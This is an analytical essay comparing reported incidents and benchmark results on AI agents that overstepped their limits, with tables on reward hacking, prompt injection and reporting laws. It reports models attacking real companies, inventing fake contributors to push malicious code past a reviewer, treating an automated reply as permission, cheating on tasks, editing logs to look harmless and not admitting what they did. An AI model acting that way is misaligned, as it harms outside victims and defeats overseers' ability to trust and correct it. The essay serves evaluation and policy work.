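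A row of zeros, like the one for Hugging Face, often means only that a test was too hard or too artificial to produce the behaviour. To guard against this, Anthropic made the attack technically easy, so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. It also ran a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating, and this version attacked in 38% of runs, with an interval of roughly 26% to 52%. The scenario can therefore produce the attack, which makes the zeros more informative. However, the test used a lone agent reading notes supposedly left by other agents, while the real attack involved hundreds of agents working together for days.

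These tests also put models in only roughly the same situation. The auditor reacts to what a model does, so two models in the same scenario can face quite different events. The auditor also pushes the model towards misbehaviour, and Anthropic says the resulting rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Nobody knows how often an impossible task with unclear permissions comes up in real use, so the 82% figure can't be used to forecast how models will behave there.

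To compare models on identical text, Anthropic cut three of its incident transcripts just before a harmful step and had nine models, including the internal research model, take the next turn. Opus 5 declined to go ahead in every re-run of the Mythos 5 transcript, about half the re-runs of the Opus 4.7 transcript, and almost none of the re-runs of the research model's transcript. It would tie for first in a ranking based on the Mythos 5 transcript and place near the bottom in one based on the research model's. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining between about 75% and 85% of the time across the three transcripts. However, each re-run covers only one turn, in which a model continues a course of action that another model chose.

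### Astra and the supply-chain attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar comparison of OpenAI's models in September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The runs were simulated, and AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers.

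The first two percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If that was the sample, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time between two equally prone models. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance, and Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 44%.

The simulation resembled AISI's real incident in July. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that the testers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra proposed an unauthorised attack, picked a piece of third-party software and wrote malicious code for it. It invented contributors who submitted harmless changes and then posted comments supporting one another, until a simulated reviewer approved the code.

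OpenAI noted that nobody had told the agents in July how they could and couldn't use the internet. AISI tested whether that mattered by giving Astra clearer instructions that confined the exercise to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on the simulated internet. Unclear wording therefore can't fully explain its behaviour.

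Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It's hard to decide how much this should count against Astra. Asking was the right thing to do, and a human supervisor would presumably have refused, so the 29.2% may overstate what Astra would do under supervision, though companies also run agents overnight with nobody there to answer.

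How often a model completes an attack also depends on its skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a separate AISI test of hacking ability, in which the models had to take over a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have completed fewer supply-chain attacks partly because it was worse at them. Skill probably isn't the full explanation, because AISI found that Astra more often engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities, some of which, such as posting from fake accounts, take little skill.

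OpenAI's own tests of web browsing and office work ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including making unauthorised transactions and getting round controls. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but it is compatible with AISI's, because a model can be more careful with a customer's files and more reckless during a hacking exercise. OpenAI's kind of test, preferably run by somebody else, is more relevant to a company that wants an agent for office work, and AISI's to one that wants an agent to attack its own network.

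### Who cheats on ordinary tasks?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is scored instead of doing the work properly. It is much more common than breaking into companies, so testers can measure it with far fewer runs. It may also be related to break-ins, since the only model trained to cheat was also the only one that attacked the simulated Hugging Face.

Gray Swan launched the widest current comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios, all ordinary tasks, and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

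| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

iAfrica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and that open-weight models from Nvidia, Moonshot and the Chinese company Z.ai were among the worst.

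The gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is so large that it almost certainly reflects a real difference on these tasks. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is harder to interpret. With 25 scenarios, an average of 4% can't distinguish a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others from a model with a 4% chance of cheating in each. The first has a specific fault that its developer could probably fix, while the second is slightly unreliable everywhere.

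Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the choice of Gemini model matters more than the choice between Gemini 4 Neon and a Claude model. Felony Bench combines all of a developer's models into one bar, which would hide such a difference even if every incident were known.

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means that outsiders can't check whether a scenario was fair or whether the grader was right to call something cheating. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has ties to companies whose models it tests. It developed 12 other benchmarks with Nvidia, and its change log for 2 December mentions a credit for Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark, which suggests that Meta contributed in some way. There is no sign of favouritism towards Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst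 on another of the tracker's tests.

That test covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Google did best. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the Nvidia model. A developer can therefore be near the top of one list and at the bottom of another on the same website, although the two results came from different Gemini models.

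Other tests of cheating partly match Gray Swan's ranking of the models, but the rates differ. On CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test, but Grok and Gemini again did far worse. Two independent tests are unlikely to agree by chance on a gap this large. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's researchers, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the cheating, so these rates also depend on the prompt.

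*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four developers on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that grades the work. Rates of taking the shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate, the highest on this test, would fall in the middle of the table above, which is a good reason never to compare percentages from different benchmarks.

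In July, AISI ran its own comparison of cheating in cyber evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives attempted cheating rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Cheating was defined as any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to reach the goal. Every model AISI tested attempted it at least sometimes. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, models often failed to admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

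Cheating also distorts measurements of ability. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of human work. *The Automated Understudy*, from Notes from the Circus, reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if runs with cheating were dropped, and more than 270 if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. Even when the tasks are identical, a comparison needs the same scoring rule for every model.

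### The test results beside the tally

| Developer | Felony Bench, August | Gray Swan: reward hacking | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 4.1% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.8% to 1.1% | – |
| Meta | 1 | – | 39% |
| Google | 0 | 8.0% to 62.8% | 75% |
| Moonshot | 0 | Among the worst | – |
| xAI | Not listed | 50.9% | 78% |

Gray Swan's results reverse the tally's order much as CheatBench's do, so it's tempting to conclude that the tally had the order upside down.

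However, the columns describe different models. Most of OpenAI's points came from the Hugging Face episode in July, where nearly all the agents ran on an unreleased research model. Gray Swan tested GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Neither had been released in July, and OpenAI had months to change its training before those tests.

Cheating on a task and breaking into a company are also different behaviours. Reward hacking in training may make break-ins more likely, but a model could easily do one without the other. The conditions were very different too. Most of the tally's points come from long hacking exercises with safeguards off, while Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks.

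The test results and the tally therefore can't refute each other. Anthropic's models did break into three companies, however well Opus 5.5 behaves on a benchmark. Google's score on the tally was low in August because the company had not disclosed incidents it already knew about.

The tally and Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario do agree about Mythos 5. The model accounted for five of Anthropic's eight points, four for the AISI episode and one for the malicious package, and it was also the clear outlier in the scenario. A reader who took the tally as a warning about Mythos 5 would have been right, but extending that warning to Anthropic's models in general would have been wrong about Sonnet 5, which had the lowest rate of the eight models tested.

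### When a model thinks nothing is real

All of these comparisons share the weakness that a model may notice it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it thinks somebody is watching, so its test results will look better than its normal behaviour.

In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The narrower term "oversight gaming" means acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was supposed to measure. OpenAI currently measures only the metagaming that appears in a model's written reasoning, so its figure misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

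In the hacking scenarios, evaluation awareness seems to have the opposite effect. A model that believes the company, its customers and its database are invented may conclude that attacking them hurts nobody. In every run of Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario where the model took a severely harmful action, it had described the situation as fake in some way. When Mythos 5 caused severe harm, it treated the entire environment as simulated 76% of the time. In the other 24%, which make up about a fifth of all its runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors.

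Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 for two reasons. They were less likely to decide that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were less likely to do something severely harmful. The second reason is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on how convincing the simulation was. Anthropic admits that its simulations could be unconvincing, for example because an AI wrote the supposedly human messages and they sounded AI-written.

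A simulation can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose two models, X and Y, each cause harm in 60% of the runs they think are simulated and in 2% of the runs they think are real. X recognises a simulation 90% of the time and never mistakes the real internet for one. Y recognises a simulation 30% of the time and mistakes the real internet for one 20% of the time.

| | Model X | Model Y |
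|---|---|---|
| Harm in the test | 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 2% = 54% | 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 2% = 19% |
| Harm on the real internet | 2% | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 2% = 14% |

X looks nearly three times as dangerous in the test but is actually about seven times safer. Real models may not differ this neatly, but recognising a simulation and recognising a real system are clearly separate judgements. Mythos 5 correctly identified Anthropic's simulation, then used the same argument to wrongly conclude that the real internet was simulated. A test in a simulated world can measure how a model behaves once it believes that nothing is real, but not how often it will mistake real systems for simulated ones.

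For the same reason, it isn't very comforting that the newer models acted only after stating that their environment was simulated. The statement was true, and a human security tester would also attack a simulated company without hesitation. But a model that relies on this judgement is safe only when the judgement is correct, and three of the summer's most serious runs show how a model can get it wrong or never consider whether its environment is real.

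AISI also names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results. It concludes from the transcripts and earlier incidents only that it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. That conclusion is cautious given the 29.2% rate, and probably correct.

### Did the tests predict the incidents?

Anthropic's tests before release did not show that Mythos 5 would behave as it did. On alignment evaluations, the released version scored slightly worse than the version trained to accept failure on impossible tasks, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. The released version also scored about as well as the earlier Mythos Preview. Months later, on a test designed around the incidents, its rate was 82%, more than twice that of any other model.

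Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, so this failure didn't require the model to hide anything. Anthropic is now adding tests that run for thousands of turns, tasks that are impossible as written, and settings with several agents.

AISI's faulty July test accidentally compared seven models on the same two ranges, which provides some evidence on whether the new simulations match behaviour on the live internet. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). Mythos 5 was the worst model in both that test and Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario. However, Anthropic designed its scenario to reproduce what had happened in July, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be. The two rates for Mythos 5 also differ by a factor of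 four, presumably because the auditor pushed the model and Anthropic counted different actions.

The comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol is closer, but there were too few live runs to draw a firm conclusion. The model completed a supply-chain attack in 6.3% of AISI's simulated runs and in none of its 35 runs on the live internet. If the live rate were also 6.3%, 35 runs would still produce no attacks about 10% of the time. The July result is therefore consistent with either an accurate simulation or one that overstates the attack rate.

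AISI considers past incidents a valuable source of tests, and its simulation and Anthropic's both support this view, since each produced the behaviour often enough to compare models. But AISI also calls detecting kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question". Mythos 5.1's 0% for sandbox escapes is good evidence about the coding tasks in that scenario, but it may not predict the model's behaviour on kinds of task that haven't been tested. Before July, Mythos 5 also had acceptable results on every kind of task that Anthropic had thought to test.

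## What would a comparable record need?

Tests can compare models only in situations that somebody has thought to build, so incidents remain the best source of information about other situations. But most entries in public tallies give little more than a company, a date and a sentence or two about what happened, which isn't enough to compare two incidents.

Each field in the form below addresses one of those problems. A record needs the model's version and training stage because nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. It needs the instructions because a single operator message stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's re-runs. The number of exposed runs provides the missing denominator. The evidence the agent had that its target was real helps readers distinguish a model that was fooled from one that knew and carried on. Recording four dates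 instead of one lets readers tell slow detection from slow disclosure.

The form is filled in here for the AISI test in July and for the break-in by Meta's model.

| Field | AISI episode | Meta case |
|---|---|---|
| Model and training stage | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations that customers can't buy | Not confirmed; Muse Spark 1.1 according to unnamed sources |
| Safeguards | Cyber classifiers off | Not stated |
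| What the agent was told | Prompt published; no rule on how to use the internet | Not stated |
| What it could reach | The open internet, on purpose | The open internet, by mistake |
| Who ran the test | AISI | Irregular, for Meta |
| Exposed runs | 122, of which 43 by Mythos 5 and 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated |
| Runs with unsanctioned action | 10 | Not stated |
| What was affected | GitHub, an open-source project and its maintainer, and other people; no harm found | One unnamed third-party service; accounts of the damage conflict |
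| Evidence that the target was real | Mixed, according to AISI | Not stated |
| Who detected it | AISI's security team | Irregular told Meta; who noticed first is unclear |
| Date of the act | 25 to 28 July | Not stated |
| Date of detection | 28 July | Not stated |
| Date the victims heard | Before publication for GitHub; no exact date | By 14 August, according to Irregular |
| Date of publication | 4 August | 5 August, through the press |

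AISI could complete most of this within a week of finding the problem. It found the problem partly by luck, because it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

One of the fields AISI completed is still in dispute. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, from eSecurity Planet, reports that OpenAI said the prompt prohibited its model's two actions. This conflicts with AISI's account of the prompt and with OpenAI's own comment on it elsewhere. The report may have misstated OpenAI's position, but readers can check the prompt itself. A record should therefore include the actual instructions rather than a summary of them.

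### What the blanks in Meta's form prevent

Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in the American public radio report *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. IT Masters Mag's *Modelo de AI de Meta hackea accidentalmente a una empresa* notes that Meta had not explained what the model changed in the company's systems. Some gaps were excusable in August because Meta was responding to a newspaper story, but they are harder to excuse now because the full retrospective it promised doesn't seem to have appeared.

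The most serious omission is the number of exposed runs. Without it, a single point on Felony Bench could come from a model that attacks strangers fairly often or from one that almost never does. If Meta's model had 10 exposed runs and broke into one company, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. With 1,000 exposed runs, the range would be 0.003% to 0.6%.

Irregular's statements suggest that several developers' models were given the same scenario with the same faulty connection. If so, their break-in rates could allow an unusually good comparison of the models. But outsiders cannot make that comparison without knowing how many runs each model had, which Irregular presumably knows, and whether each developer used the same prompt and safeguards.

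No one can say whether Meta has fixed the problem. The CheatBench result for Muse Spark 1.3 can't be compared with the break-in unless Meta confirms which version was involved and says how far through training it was.

People tend to fill in details that a record leaves blank. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) page lists the break-in under that model, although the entry's title names only "Meta AI Model". The more specific identification comes from an unnamed source, so anyone who used that page to count incidents by model would be treating the source's claim as fact. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades the evidence for each attack as a whole. Grading each field separately would be more useful here, because it is confirmed that Meta's model broke in but only reported which model it was.

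### Grading severity

Even a complete form does not establish how serious an incident was. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a scale six months before the summer's disclosures. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) draws on the way intelligence agencies warn of threats and cites Britain's terrorism threat levels as a model. It defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer stop it or reverse the results.

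The scale relies on seven warning signs, which they call indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals
- manipulation of people, including through cooperation with other AI systems
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as using access the system was not given
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
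- drift, in which a system gradually loses its alignment after deployment

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators seen in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indicators seen only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; or signs that the behaviour is growing more frequent or sophisticated |
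| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or autonomous behaviour that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control has failed, corrections don't work and harm is large-scale; or a system has acted successfully on misaligned goals, with effects that spread through critical infrastructure |

On 6 August, IST rated the incidents at Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI Level 2 because the agents had affected real systems, which IST treated as a move from testing into production, and because all the incidents involved unauthorised resource acquisition.

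The published criteria don't clearly lead to that answer. IST itself found two indicators in the Hugging Face attack (unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation) and three in the AISI case (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation). Two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3, because the criteria at that level are joined by "and/or". The AISI case also meets part of Level 4, because the agent, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But the agent didn't cause measurable harm, and a single case can't be widespread.

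Level 1 is also defensible. AISI insists that its incident took place in a controlled evaluation, not in ordinary use. If "production" means products in customers' hands, none of IST's three cases counts as a production incident. The choice between Level 1 and Level 3 then depends on how to read "production" and an "and/or", and IST doesn't explain how it read either. The case for Level 3 was stronger by October, because agents had also overstepped while doing web research and while handling an Australian's gym booking.

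Part of the difficulty is that the levels mostly describe the state of the world rather than the severity of one event. This suits a threat level, which is meant to show how worried people should be, but it makes the scale awkward for weighting entries in a tally. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues seem to have intended the scale as a threat level, and in February they declined to say which level the world was at.

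METR's tiers do grade single incidents, by how much oversight it would have taken to catch the agent. A third approach comes from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control by how severe the outcome is and how long it persists. The summer's incidents would presumably all fall under the lowest degree, "deviation", because people could stop the agents and the damage was limited.

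Unlike a flat count, a scale can rank a cancelled gym reservation below a break-in at Hugging Face. But a scale that is mainly about catastrophe leaves little room to separate cases at the bottom, where all the known ones are. IST considered the AISI case the most concerning of the three but still had to give all three the same level. Levels also can't be added, since nobody can say how many Level 2 incidents equal a Level 4. Readers can check a grade only if the grader gives reasons for it.

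A record would be better if it graded damage and conduct separately and published both grades next to the form. Readers could then sort by damage if they care about victims, or by conduct if they want to know what models are inclined to do.

### What the law requires

The EU has required incident reports on the largest AI models since August 2025, and by March 2026 California had a reporting law in force and New York had passed one. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) was therefore too sweeping when it stated that month that AI developers have no duty to report incidents of this kind or to let outsiders investigate them. But the claim is nearly right for the summer's break-ins, because they fell far below the reporting thresholds, particularly those in the American laws.

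| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", usually with death or injury | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to property |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
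| Who sees the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which can pass it on | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Published | Only anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 | An annual report on AI safety | No duty to publish |
| Internal testing | Covered, above the threshold | Covered, above the threshold | Doubtful before a model is on the market |

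The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, one after unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the other after a loss of control. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The listed causes include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, so the legislature foresaw events like the Hugging Face incident, but on a far larger scale.

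The fourth kind, which requires no victim, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the evaluation was designed to bring out that behaviour. The Hugging Face agents may come close to meeting this definition. They aimed to fool a scorer that they believed OpenAI was running, and some pretended to run one command while running another. The benchmark was meant to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception probably wouldn't apply. OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test doesn't make a catastrophe materially more likely, and no court has interpreted that standard.

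The AISI case looks worse but fits the fourth kind less well, because Mythos 5 deceived a volunteer, not Anthropic. Any duty to report it would fall on Anthropic, because SB 53 puts that duty on the model's developer and not on testers such as AISI and Irregular.

New York's law gives developers less time to report an incident and requires less certainty that one has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a summary from the bill's sponsor, contrasts its 72-hour deadline with California's 15 days, says that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and promises wider access to the reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). An earlier version, passed by the legislature in 2025, would also have covered a model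 that acted autonomously without a user's request, if this was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The final text is much closer to California's and probably leaves out most of the summer's incidents for the same reasons.

Even a report that met both laws would leave most of the form above empty. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the same four items as California's law: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The last item shows that lawmakers in both states were considering activity inside the companies. Neither law requires the number of runs, the state of the safeguards or the instructions.

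The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights law. The accompanying voluntary code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could plausibly qualify if it had enough of a connection to the EU.

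It is unclear whether incidents during testing must be reported. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, although the code expects developers to manage risks throughout a model's life. Opus 4.7 was on the market when it attacked a real company, but the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not. A lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable for the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and exempt for the rest.

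Another weakness of California's deadline is that it runs from discovery. Anthropic told the police about its model's false tip nine days after finding it, so it would have met a 15-day limit despite the long delay before the discovery. A duty to report needs to be paired with a duty to search, because otherwise developers that search less will have fewer incidents to report.

### Proposals for better reporting

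In her August letter to Meta, Blunt Rochester called for federal disclosure obligations specifically for evaluations of frontier models. These would close the main gap in existing laws, but the letter doesn't say what developers would have to disclose.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, already contains a broad enough definition. It counts a system as out of control if, among other things, the system behaves contrary to instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. This definition would cover practically every incident of the summer, without requiring a death. However, the bill is about government evaluation of AI systems, and a reporting law with the same definition would also cover every coding assistant that edits the wrong file. The reporting law would need a second condition, such as an effect on somebody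 outside the test.

Other proposals concern what a report should contain. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, so that governments could compare incidents across borders. It covers AI harm in general, so a form for agents would have to add details such as exposed runs and network access. IST asked in August what a standard disclosure form should look like. It considered AISI's disclosure the most comprehensive of those it analysed, so that disclosure is a sensible starting point.

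A confidential scheme would go further than any of these, because developers could report incidents that they would never publish. Aviation's version has worked since the 1970s. AI has had a very small trial of the idea, when companies anonymously told METR about two incidents that the public would otherwise know nothing about. Anonymous reports can't be used to compare developers, but a confidential scheme may still be worthwhile because it would help people learn how sandboxes fail.

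Outside researchers need protection too, because they found several of the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for flaws in general-purpose AI, a shared channel for sending those reports to every affected developer, and legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith. A shared channel would have suited the Irregular case, where the same fault affected four developers.

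Readers would still have to trust whoever fills in the form, though independent access to transcripts would reduce that need. The outside reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic are precedents, and AISI said it intended to have METR review its own incident. But these reviews all require an invitation, and the host can limit the questions, as OpenAI did. An investigator with a standing right of access could at least check the fields that outsiders cannot see, such as the number of exposed runs and the date staff first noticed something.

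### Cost, lawsuits and exposed victims

The objection about cost is weakest for the fields that describe the test, because whoever sets up a run already knows the model, the prompt, the safeguards and the intended network access, and can store them automatically. AISI filled in those fields while it was still dealing with the incident. Searching old transcripts is much more expensive. Anthropic reviewed 481 million, and small companies couldn't do that. SB 53 is a precedent for sparing them, because it imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

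Legal risk is a better objection. A plaintiff could use a detailed form to show what the company knew and when, and OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over Hugging Face. California addresses this by exempting reports from its public records law. The exemption protects companies from newspapers but much less from the state, because the attorney general can pass reports to other authorities and can also sue for up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to report.

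Aviation goes further by waiving penalties, but this is harder to justify for AI agents. A near miss between two aircraft usually causes no loss, whereas a break-in has a victim who may want compensation. A fair compromise would be for the regulator to waive its own penalties when unintentional incidents are reported promptly, and to leave victims free to sue.

Companies may also object that some fields, such as how many tests they run, reveal trade secrets. SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The same rule would greatly improve an incident form. Readers learn more from "Withheld because the investigation is still open" than from an empty cell, and the developer has something to update.

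The victims' objection deserves the most weight, since they never agreed to take part. Publishing a company's name can reveal a weakness it hasn't fixed and may embarrass it in front of its customers. The form can omit the name and any description of how the agent got in, as long as it gives the type of organisation, what the agent reached and whether the victim has been told. The tester could also give each victim a random code and share it with every developer involved. If the entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all carried the same code, readers would know that one small website had been broken into three times without learning whose it was.
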